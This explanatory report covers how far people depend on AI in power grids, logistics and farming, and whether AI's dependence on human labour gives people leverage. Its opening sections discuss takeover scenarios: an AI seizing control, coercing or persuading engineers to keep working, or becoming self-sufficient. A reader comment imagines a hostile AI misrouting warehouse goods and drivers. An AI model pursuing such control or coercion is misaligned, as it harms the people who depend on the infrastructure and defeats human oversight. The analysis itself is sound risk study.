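# Human dependence on AI-operated power grids, logistics and agriculture

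## What does it mean to depend on AI-run infrastructure, and why would that give anyone leverage?

Power grids, freight networks and farms all use computers to decide what their equipment does next. Many of those computers follow rules that engineers wrote, but some now use models trained on data, which is what people usually mean by AI. A party's dependence on such a system is how much harm it would suffer if it lost the system, given how long it can hold out and how fast it can find a substitute. Dependence can give somebody else leverage, which is the ability to change a party's behaviour by threatening to withhold what it depends on.

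Writers on AI risk have debated the opposite case, in which AI depends on people. AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs that people provide, which seems to give people leverage over AI. Whether that leverage could weaken, or even reverse, depends partly on how much people come to need AI.

### The argument that AI needs people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in a short essay that AI's dependence on people gives them leverage. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that the AI would then probably die too, because data centres need electricity, and people run the power plants and replace broken parts of the grid. GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing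 for AI, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires a global supply chain with only a few firms at each step, and engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

A very capable AI might be able to work all this out alone, but AI Impacts argues that it would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. Even robots with hands as good as a person's would have to learn the jobs. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it running its own chip plant far more easily than they would notice it lying about its intentions. It could force or persuade skilled workers to carry on, but it would need all the relevant ones, across many countries, and not just a small group it had chosen.

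The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the scenario already assumes long-term goals, since those give an AI a reason to seize resources, and an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them. AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, so some danger remains.

The reply about forced or persuaded workers looks like the weakest of these. An AI that had taken control might only need power-plant engineers to keep turning up for work, as they do now for wages, and wouldn't need to win them all over. One reader of the essay complained more broadly that it leaves out how an AI would try to solve the problem, and so misses obvious partial fixes. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

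Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she asks when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She points out that capability alone would not be enough, because people might keep building and maintaining power plants themselves even after AI could do it through robots. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build the robots in time. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

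In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, give estimates that differ by decades. Lee sees a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and he thinks today's humanoid robots are nowhere near that. He worries as much about repair, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't be worth its cost. Six years before the conversation, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robot company has grown a lot since, but the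 robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Once someone has a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

Cotra replies that manufacturers already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands. She leans towards thinking that software limits them more than hardware does. If so, better AI would already have a growing stock of robots to operate. She also allows for a stranger route, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work to develop small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, without needing humanoids.

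They also differ over tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production limits the growth of AI and companies can make money by speeding it up. She also expects future systems to be able to learn unfamiliar jobs by doing them badly at first and then improving. Lee suspects that chip makers have already automated most of the routine work, which would leave people with the awkward work of fixing broken machines.

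Nobody has the data to settle how many people today's AI requires. Cotra says she doesn't know, and would like a detailed map of what people and robots each do in producing chips and power. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. He thinks an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would still need a very large workforce because the jobs are spread out, and someone who does the last 1% of the work at a mine in Chile has to be there.

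People's leverage depends a good deal on how many of them an AI would need. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be hard to coerce or replace. Cotra points out that if an AI needed only a few hundred, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She also thinks AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it while people still did key physical jobs. So even if the AI Impacts argument is right, it mainly gives an AI with long-term goals a reason not to kill everyone yet. To make such an AI do what they want, people would also have to be willing to stop work and able to live with the consequences.

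### Could the dependence run both ways?

A second post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence gives an example from farming. If every person stopped farm work, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters can't yet farm by themselves. If every machine disappeared instead, she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines complement each other, and taking away either one prevents most of what the other could do.

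A system can therefore depend on human labour even when people could hardly survive without the system. If AI came to matter as much to farming as tractors do now, people could still shut it down by refusing to maintain it, but they would go hungry. This is why people might worry that switching AI off could one day do them too much harm. Cotra's example doesn't show that anyone already depends on AI in this way, because her machines are tractors, weeders and tillers, and a tractor with no learned model in it is just as hard to give up.

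### Power as the other party's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the link between dependence and power long before anyone applied it to AI. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objects to treating power as something a person simply has. Somebody may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so power belongs to a relation between two parties. He writes the idea as an equation:

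Pab = Dba

The left side is A's power over B, measured by how much resistance A could overcome from B. The right side is B's dependence on A. It rises with how much B cares about what A can provide or deny, and falls as B gains other ways of getting it, allowing for their drawbacks. A builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, but much less on any one of ten.

In a second equation, Pba = Dab, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. The two powers don't cancel out, and Emerson calls the difference between them A's power advantage. If two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but if the dependence is deep, each still has a lot of power over the other. Cotra's farm involves deep dependence of this kind.

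*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) retells a story from the writer Norman Angell that points to a limit on such leverage. Two men are far from shore in a leaky boat, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he bails harder, and the bailer answers that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that force works less well the more two parties need each other, which Baldwin treats as a plausible claim to test. In Emerson's terms, the rower still has power over the bailer, and a milder threat, such as rowing more slowly for an hour, might well work.

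Emerson's parties are people or groups, so relying on a piece of infrastructure doesn't by itself give anyone leverage. If a utility owns its control software outright and can run it without anyone's permission, a bug could do the utility enormous damage without giving any outsider leverage. But if the software stops working whenever its maker withdraws a licence, the maker does gain leverage. An AI would have leverage of its own only if it could withhold a service and set conditions for restoring it.

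In Emerson's scheme, the weaker party, B, can improve its position in four ways. It can care less about what A provides, get it elsewhere, give A more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that A has no alternative to dealing with them. For a utility or a haulage firm, getting it elsewhere often means keeping a second supplier or a fallback, which is a simpler system or procedure ready to take over.

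### Being hit and staying hit

In *Interdependence in World Politics* (2012), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye apply similar ideas to relations between states and distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a change elsewhere harms a country before it alters its policies, and vulnerability is how much the change still harms the country after it has adjusted as well as it can.

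Their example is two countries that each import 35% of their oil. A price rise may hurt both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. For the same reason, they don't conclude that the United States was vulnerable just because it imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium. That depends on how much money and time it would take to find a substitute.

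Baldwin would go further and use the word dependence only for the second idea. In the older usage he documents, a party depends on a relationship if breaking it would cause that party a loss, and sensitivity alone doesn't imply such a loss. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country's gain from trade is the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped. The economist Barry Eichengreen credits Hirschman with showing how a dominant state could deliberately shape its trade so that disruptions would hurt its partners more than itself.

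Baldwin's usage suits infrastructure better. If a computer failure stops a port for an afternoon, the port is sensitive to the failure. It is dependent to the extent that staff can't find another way to move containers over the following days.

A rough measure captures this:

harm = daily loss × max(0, replacement time − buffer time)

Buffer time is how long stocks, reserves or slack can prevent serious harm after a system stops. Replacement time is how long it takes to restore adequate service by other means. The "max" makes the result zero when the replacement arrives before the buffer runs out.

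A hypothetical food distributor loses the software it uses to plan deliveries. Its shops hold three days of stock, after which the company loses $2 million a day, and it needs ten days to get an adequate substitute working. The outage therefore costs it $2 million × (10 − 3), or $14 million. Doubling the stock to six days would cut the loss to $8 million. A rehearsed paper procedure that restored deliveries within three days would prevent the loss, even though the company would use the software just as much as before.

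The formula is crude because it assumes that each day without a service does the same harm, when a hospital's fifth day without power is surely worse than its first. It also leaves out the cost of the substitute, which both Emerson and Keohane and Nye would count. It does, however, also apply to an AI's own dependence. Working GPUs give an AI a buffer of years against the loss of chip factories, but that is little use if the power fails first, so its shortest buffer is the one that matters.

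Harm of $14 million also doesn't mean that somebody can extract $14 million. Whoever makes the threat must be able to carry it out, and would suffer losses of its own by doing so. Keohane and Nye warn that much of a bargaining advantage is lost in turning it into results, partly because the more dependent side may be more willing to suffer. That side may also retaliate. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an economic embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. A later theory, from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, concerns states that control the central points of a network others rely on.

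### Four kinds of system

None of this shows whether people depend on AI itself. "AI-run" can describe at least four arrangements, which would fail in different ways.

Conventional automation controls a system with fixed rules, feedback loops or mathematical optimisation that engineers wrote, and uses no learned model. Examples range from a thermostat to a program that works out the cheapest mix of power stations to meet demand.

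In the next arrangement, a learned model only makes forecasts. It might predict tomorrow's electricity demand from past demand and the weather. A person or an ordinary program then decides what to do. If the model disappeared, the operator could go back to an older forecasting method and carry larger reserves to cover the bigger errors. That might be expensive, but the equipment would keep running.

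AI can also advise an operator. For instance, it can recommend another route for a lorry, and the dispatcher decides whether to use it. Losing this advice does little harm while dispatchers can still plan routes themselves, but it does more harm once they have forgotten how.

An AI system that acts, usually called an AI controller, uses a learned model to set or directly influence what physical equipment does. If it fails, something else has to take over the controls, possibly within seconds.

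A society could depend completely on conventional automation and hardly at all on AI controllers. If a warehouse stops because its stock database has crashed, that is good evidence that it needs the database, but almost no evidence about whether it needs a learned model that was predicting next week's orders on another machine. To find the dependence on AI, one has to imagine removing only the learned model. Suppose the food distributor's planning software includes a learned model, and the company can switch to an older rule-based planner within a day. Losing the whole system still costs the company $14 million, but losing the model alone costs nothing by the same formula, because the shops have three days of stock.

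The boundaries blur in practice, since a dispatcher who accepts every recommendation without looking has more or less let the AI act. Software can also move physical things by instructing people. A reader commenting on an earlier article in Understanding AI described Amazon warehouse workers as mainly picking and packing what the computer tells them to. The reader said a hostile AI in charge of that computer could ship goods wherever it liked without the workers knowing, and one in control of a mapping service could send drivers into traffic jams. The article's author found it plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and said the right response was to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure.

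## How much of balancing a power grid is done by algorithms, and how much by AI?

Algorithms do most of the balancing on a power grid, but few of them are AI. Supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. Physics and fixed rules correct imbalances in the first seconds, and mathematical optimisation is used to plan the following minutes and hours. Learned models mostly provide forecasts and advice for those plans, although some may also help decide when batteries and household devices use power.

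Grid operators can tell how well supply matches demand from the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down together and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse.

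### Five timescales of balancing

| Task | Typical timescale | What decides | Could a person do it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Physics | No |
| Automatic local response | Under a second to about 30 seconds | Fixed rules in each machine | No |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds, over several minutes | A central feedback loop | Only roughly, by phone |
| Economic dispatch | About every five minutes | Optimisation, which operators can overrule | Yes, at a higher cost |
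| Day-ahead scheduling | Hours | Optimisation, using forecasts that often come from learned models | Yes |

The spinning parts of a large generator can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so they hold a lot of energy. When a power station fails, the other generators immediately supply the missing power by giving up some of that energy, and they slow down as they do so. Engineers call this inertia. For the first moment after a loss, the frequency falls at this rate:

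rate of frequency change = ΔP × f0 / (2 × stored energy)

ΔP is the lost power and f0 is the normal frequency. The 2 is there because a spinning object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so losing 1% of its energy slows it by only about 0.5%.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1 gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If its generators hold 200 GW-seconds of energy, the frequency starts to fall by 1 × 50 / (2 × 200), or 0.125 Hz per second. If they hold only 50 GW-seconds, it starts to fall by 0.5 Hz per second. Britain's grid starts cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 Hz. If nothing responded and the rate stayed the same, the first grid would reach 48.8 Hz in 9.6 seconds and the second in 2.4 seconds. Neither is long enough for an operator to work out what has failed and phone another power station.

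The equipment in each power station therefore has to respond by itself. A device called a governor measures the grid's frequency and lets more steam or water into the turbine when the frequency drops. With a typical setting, a 500-megawatt (MW) plant might add 50 MW for every 0.2 Hz the frequency falls, as long as it has that much spare capacity. If governors can't stop the fall, relays in substations cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies. Governors and relays both follow rules that engineers chose in advance.

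Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency too low, because they supply extra power only while it is low. Automatic generation control corrects this over the next few minutes. Every few seconds, a central computer compares the frequency and the power flowing to neighbouring grids with their planned values, then sends selected power stations instructions to raise or lower their output. If the computer failed, operators could phone the power stations instead, but the frequency would be less steady, especially when wind or solar output was changing quickly.

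Economic dispatch works out the cheapest way to meet demand over the next few minutes without overloading any lines. Suppose a town needs 1,000 MW. One plant can supply up to 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and another can supply the rest at $50. The cheapest plan takes 600 MW from the first and 400 MW from the second. If the line from the first plant can carry only 500 MW, the second has to produce 100 MW more, and the cost rises by $3,000 an hour. A real program does the same thing for hundreds of plants and thousands of lines. An operator without it could still work down a list of plants from cheapest to most expensive and leave wide safety margins, which would cost more.

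Some plants take hours to start, so operators also have to decide the day before which ones should be running. An optimisation program makes this choice using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, and learned models are used most often for these forecasts. If a model forecasts 3 GW of solar power and clouds leave only 2 GW, the operator has to find another gigawatt. A bad forecast can be expensive, and dangerous if reserves are low, but operators usually have minutes or hours to respond.

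### When software replaces spinning machines

Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms are inverter-based resources. They connect to the grid through power electronics instead of a directly coupled spinning generator, so they don't inherently slow a fall in the grid's frequency. As they replace conventional plants, the stored energy in the formula decreases. In *Iberian blackout*, the power engineer Janusz Bialek describes this as a move from a grid that runs on physics to one that runs on software, and adds that software can fail in a way that physics can't.

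Software can also act very fast. A battery needs no steam, so its software can raise its output within a fraction of a second of measuring a fall in frequency. Suppose that in the grid with 50 GW-seconds of stored energy, batteries deliver 0.8 GW half a second after the 1 GW loss. By then the frequency has fallen 0.25 Hz. The remaining shortfall of 0.2 GW lowers it by only 0.1 Hz per second, so the full fall of 1.2 Hz takes another 9.5 seconds. The total of 10 seconds is slightly longer than in the grid with four times as much stored energy and no batteries. But the extra time now depends on a control program instead of the weight of the generators, so the grid loses it if the program fails.

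Most inverters today are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's alternating voltage and feed in current to match it. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and frequency, much as a spinning generator does. If a power station fails nearby, more power flows out of the grid-forming inverter almost at once, before it has measured any change in frequency. The inverter needs a source of energy for this, usually a battery, and the extra power is limited because its electronics can't carry much more than their normal current. Some grid-forming inverters can also help to restart a grid after a blackout.

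All this is conventional automation, but it can still behave in ways nobody planned. Bialek says the control loops of different inverters may interact, and that grids around the world have had spontaneous oscillations that engineers don't understand well.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over twenty years. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that both countries lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E presented the official investigation's results in March 2026, in a briefing on its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

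The problem was voltage, which, unlike frequency, can be too high in one region and normal in another. Bialek says that Spain had more than enough inertia and that it played no role.

Controlling voltage means controlling reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without delivering any net energy. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line absorbs reactive power on balance when it carries a lot of current and produces some when it carries little, so lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

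On the morning of the blackout, wind and solar supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, much of it in the south-west. Only ten conventional plants were continuously adjusting their reactive power to steady the voltage, and according to Bialek few of them were in the south. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated across Iberia, which Bialek attributes to faulty controls at a solar plant. A second oscillation, from 12:19 to 12:22, was of a well-known kind in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

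Operators calmed the oscillations in the standard ways. They reconnected ten high-voltage lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Each measure also raised the voltage, because spreading less power over more lines left the lines lightly loaded, and fewer reactors remained to compensate. ENTSO-E says the voltage was still within its operating range at that point.

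At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada. At 12:33:16, Badajoz lost 727 MW, and a second later another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. By 12:33:19, the frequency was falling and the Iberian grid was falling out of sync with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

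Each disconnection raised the voltage further, because when a solar farm shut down, the lines carried less power and the farm stopped absorbing reactive power. The higher voltage then made more plants disconnect. The automatic system for cutting off customers, designed for power shortages, responded to the falling frequency by disconnecting customers whose equipment had been absorbing reactive power. In Bialek's account, this raised the voltage again.

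ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Spain's solar and wind farms ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in proportion to their output. A farm that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. Some conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it. Spain also allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Many plants had protection settings that didn't follow the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs.

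People were also too slow. Spain's operators switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E says the operators couldn't connect the rest in time. In terms of the dependence formula, the buffer lasted seconds, which was less time than the manual substitute needed.

The blackout therefore doesn't support a simple argument for or against automation. Automatic disconnections drove the collapse faster than any operator could respond. But Spain might have avoided it if more of its voltage control had been automatic, through reactors that switched themselves or solar farms that responded to voltage. ENTSO-E says in its online summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), that its recommendations rely on technology that grid operators can already deploy.

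Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said in October 2025 that Spain's growing reliance on renewables had played no role in the Iberian blackout, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. He also said that nothing pointed to a cyber-attack. Bialek thinks that Spain added renewables quickly without adapting how it controlled the grid, and that Portugal, Britain and Ireland adapted better. The two views differ less than they seem to, because solar farms can help control voltage if the rules allow it. Industry associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that Spanish law hadn't allowed this at the time, and that Spain changed the procedure in June 2025.

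Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, although many areas had it back sooner. Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a blackout operators either bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use a black-start plant, which can start without outside supply. They then add customers and generators gradually to keep the restored part of the grid balanced. The briefing's recommendations include better testing of black-start plants and better communication during restoration. In Ukraine in 2015, staff restored power after a cyber-attack by operating equipment by hand.

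None of the causes that ENTSO-E lists for the Spanish blackout involves a learned model. The fixed power factors, early disconnections and manually switched reactors would all have been present without any such models on the grid, so the blackout provides almost no evidence about dependence on AI.

Demand from data centres has recently changed at a similar speed. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026 because large computing sites had abruptly cut their demand or made it oscillate. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), these changes happen within seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* attributes them to ordinary protective equipment, such as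 backup power supplies and cooling drives, which can disconnect a site from the grid during a brief dip in voltage. Many of these sites train AI, but AI doesn't decide when to disconnect them. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) that the alert's seven actions aren't mandatory, although grid companies had to answer 33 questions about them by August.

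### Where grid operators use AI

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on power grids. Hydro-Québec uses learned models to forecast demand. Latitude Media's 2025 article on California's grid, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, noted that most of the energy sector's AI tools until then had been for forecasting. The Texas grid operator's white paper, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), covers uses of machine learning in both planning and operations. ERCOT presents machine learning as support for operators, who receive insights and recommendations from the models and then act.

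AI could also help operators sort alarms. A single fault can set off many of them, as equipment across the area reports the same disturbance. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the American national laboratory NLR, mentions floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, far more than a person can investigate. NLR is developing eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with a grid simulation, to help operators interpret data and to automate studies of what would happen if equipment went out of service. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has a tool called aLLarMa that turns alarms into short explanations. The online version was still an early demonstration covering one substation (EPRI, 2026).

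These are research tools. If a control room adopted one and it stopped working, alarms would still reach the operators' screens, and operators would have to sort them by priority and experience, as they did before. It would be more serious if the assistant kept working and gave a convincing but wrong explanation during an emergency.

California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further by trying AI on outage requests. An outage here means that a power station or line is out of service, often for planned maintenance, rather than a blackout. The owner asks permission, and CAISO's staff check that the request is complete and that the grid can manage without the equipment. Khaled Abdul-Rahman and Gopakumar Gopinathan, who work at CAISO, described the trial in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (2025). They explain that staff have to verify every entry because wrong or missing data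 can cause trouble when the grid is running.

The tool, called Genie, comes from the software company OATI. It divides the work between several programs called AI agents. One looks for important words in a request and its attached notes, and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches for similar past requests, and a third writes a nightly report. If an operator asks which maintenance could limit a particular transmission route tomorrow, Genie finds the relevant records and procedures and cites them in its answer. Basing answers on retrieved documents makes the language model less likely to invent something, but doesn't rule it out.

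Before building Genie, OATI met with more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they worked. It then created test cases, and in July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time. Their first measure of success was whether Genie reduced the time spent reviewing requests. This was hard to measure because CAISO first had to find out how long a review normally took.

Genie was in daily use by 2026, according to Salah Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. CAISO also oversees grid reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role receives more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day. Reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, Genie goes through over 500 of the next day's requests in less than eight minutes, so a report is ready when the reviewers start work. The reviewers can see the evidence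 for each recommendation and make the final decision.

Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so he has a product to sell. But he was reporting on a conference panel where Gopinathan presented CAISO's results, so the claim that CAISO uses Genie is quite credible. The figures measure speed, though, and he doesn't say how often Genie misses a problem that a person would have found. When asked how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing AI with older methods and keeping people involved as a second line of defence. That defence weakens if reviewers start to look only at what Genie has flagged.

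For now, CAISO probably depends on Genie very little. If Genie stopped working, reviewers would need to find the 40 hours again, and they could postpone some maintenance if they fell behind. Planning for some requests starts 90 to 120 days ahead, which gives them more time. CAISO would become more dependent if it cut its staff to match the faster process, or if requests became too numerous for people to handle without help.

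More ambitious designs also rely on older software. At the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent types of data that don't exist and sometimes ignore instructions. His laboratory's design gives them carefully organised data and has them call conventional programs that calculate how power will flow, which engineers would still have if the language model failed. A model could propose a way to relieve an overloaded line, then use one of those programs to check that its proposal wouldn't overload another.

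Marlene Wilden reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (2026) that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and poor records also hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what an AI system had read or done, or why. New York has opened an inquiry into how its utilities use AI.

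### Batteries and household devices

Learned models can come closer to controlling equipment at the edges of the grid, where companies trade stored electricity or manage their customers' demand. A battery owner makes money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Suppose a battery can deliver 200 megawatt-hours and loses 15% of the energy it takes in, so its owner has to buy about 235 megawatt-hours to fill it. At a midday price of $20 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $4,700. Selling the 200 megawatt-hours in the evening at $120 each brings in $24,000.

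Predicting when prices will peak is the hard part of selling power from a battery, because a battery that sells everything at six o'clock has nothing left at eight. Trading software forecasts the prices, makes a plan and submits offers to the market. It may use a learned model for the forecast and ordinary optimisation for the plan. If nobody checks the offers before they go in, the trading system as a whole is an AI controller, even though the grid operator's dispatch program decides which offers to accept.

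Losing the model would usually do little harm except to the battery owner's profits. The owner could assume that tomorrow's prices will match today's, or charge every midday and discharge every evening. The fast response to a fall in frequency follows a separate fixed rule and can continue as long as the battery has energy left. The grid could have a problem if many owners used the same software and it drained all their batteries too early on an evening when power was short.

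Other companies combine thousands of small devices, such as thermostats, car chargers and home batteries, so that together they act like a power station. They might delay charging cars for an hour when demand is high. The program that does this may follow a fixed rule, such as pausing every charger between five and seven o'clock, or it may be an AI controller that learns when each driver needs the car and chooses the charging times.

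RAND, an American research organisation, modelled three uses of AI in power grids during a very cold week in Europe. The first adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, which more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. The second moved demand to cheaper hours, for example by starting washing machines in the evening. This had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand. The third, AI control of wind turbines, saved almost nothing. These results come from a model of one week, so they suggest what such systems could contribute, not how much grids already rely on them.

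If the software failed, most devices would presumably go back to their own thermostats and timers, which would be dangerous if they all did it at once. Suppose an aggregator is holding back a million car chargers that would each draw 2 kilowatts, and a faulty update releases them together. Demand would jump by 2 GW, twice the loss in the earlier example. With 50 GW-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would start to fall at 1 Hz per second. An aggregator can prevent this by having each charger wait for a random time before it restarts, which requires no AI. Manufacturers' remote access to home inverters creates a similar risk.

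### If only some operators have AI

A grid has many operators, and they probably won't all adopt AI at once. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from RAND, used a simulation to ask how a mixture might perform. They adapted an existing model in which some players generate power and others buy it for groups of consumers. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, which is roughly:

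payoff = own benefit or cost − λ × |supply − demand|

Each player's payoff counts generators' costs as negative and buyers' benefits as positive. It also includes a penalty for everyone if supply and demand across the grid don't match, and a large λ makes this penalty matter to each player. At each step, network faults cut off some players, and one player gets a chance to change how much it generates or uses. It tends to choose the option with the highest payoff, but can make an inefficient choice. The researchers add up the benefits, costs and penalty to see how well the whole grid is doing.

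The researchers represented AI in this simulation by giving some players abilities that AI might bring, not by running a learned model. In different versions, those players could consider more options and information, make decisions more often, stay connected more reliably or choose the best option more consistently.

Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. The grid did well with a few AI-enabled players, but with too many it could drift away from the best overall result and settle into a worse one. Tapia and colleagues think that the players without AI acted as a buffer, because they had fewer choices and this slowed the effect of other players' bad decisions. RAND explains it rather differently in its article for general readers, saying that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves of those who had it. The working paper's account fits the simulation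 better, since the simulated players follow simple rules for choosing and don't try to understand one another.

The working paper has had no formal peer review, and the researchers say that another algorithm might not show the same problem. They measured economic welfare, not blackouts. The simulation has no spinning generators, and its steps don't correspond to seconds, so a worse result could just mean more expensive electricity. It also let AI-enabled players choose their actions freely, whereas real generators must stay within limits set by their equipment and the grid operator.

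Tapia and colleagues suggest limits of this kind as a remedy. Regulators could restrict what an AI system can do, encourage companies to use it first in less critical parts of the grid, or require backups. For example, a battery's trading software could choose when to sell, but a fixed rule would reserve the last fifth of the charge for a sudden fall in frequency.

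## What happened when computer failures stopped ports, warehouses and deliveries?

When computers failed at ports and warehouses, the ships and cranes were usually undamaged, but staff no longer knew what was in each container or where it had to go. The main stoppages lasted from two days to about five weeks. People kept some goods moving with phones and paper, usually far more slowly. All these failures involved conventional IT, such as databases, ordering systems and Windows computers, and none began with a learned model. They therefore show dependence on computers but are only indirect evidence about AI.

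### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya wrecked most of the Windows computers at A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipper. Maersk (2017) told investors that the malware got in through a program for filing taxes in Ukraine. Andrew Powell, who became the company's head of information security a year later, said that the first infected user worked in the Odessa office and that most of the damage happened within seven minutes (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*).

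NotPetya could spread through a company's network in two ways. It stole passwords from each computer it infected and used them to run copies of itself on other machines, through the same Windows tools that administrators use for remote maintenance (Microsoft, 2017). It could also exploit a flaw in Windows on machines that lacked a recent security update. Updating every machine blocked only the second route. If NotPetya found an administrator's password on one computer, it could still log in to fully updated ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* warned that a single infected computer holding such a password could infect an entire network.

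The malware displayed a ransom demand, but its real purpose seems to have been destruction. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* records that the American government blamed the Russian military, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced criminal charges in 2020. The attackers were probably targeting Ukraine, and Maersk suffered because it did business there.

Maersk's ships kept sailing normally, but the cyberattack disrupted container terminals run by its subsidiary APM Terminals. A Dutch broadcaster counted 17 of the company's 76 terminals as hit, according to Maritime Professional's *Cyber Attack Hits 17 APM Container Terminals* (2017). Terminals rely on computer records to know where each container is, which ship or lorry should take it next and who is allowed to collect it. In Los Angeles, dockworkers could unload containers but struggled to send them on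 to customers because nobody could look up the destinations. Fox Business reported that containers piled up at ports for this reason, and that Maersk accepted no new cargo for almost three days.

Maersk's chief executive said that affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days after the 2017 cyberattack, but some were out of action for much longer. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports his estimate and also says that the company's Los Angeles terminal stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July. Terminals in Spain, Morocco, Peru, India, Brazil and Argentina were working again at reduced speed by 30 June, according to APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017). Offshore Energy's *APM Terminals Port Elizabeth Still Affected by Cyber Attack* reported that the Port Elizabeth terminal in New Jersey still wasn't accepting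 exports two weeks after the attack.

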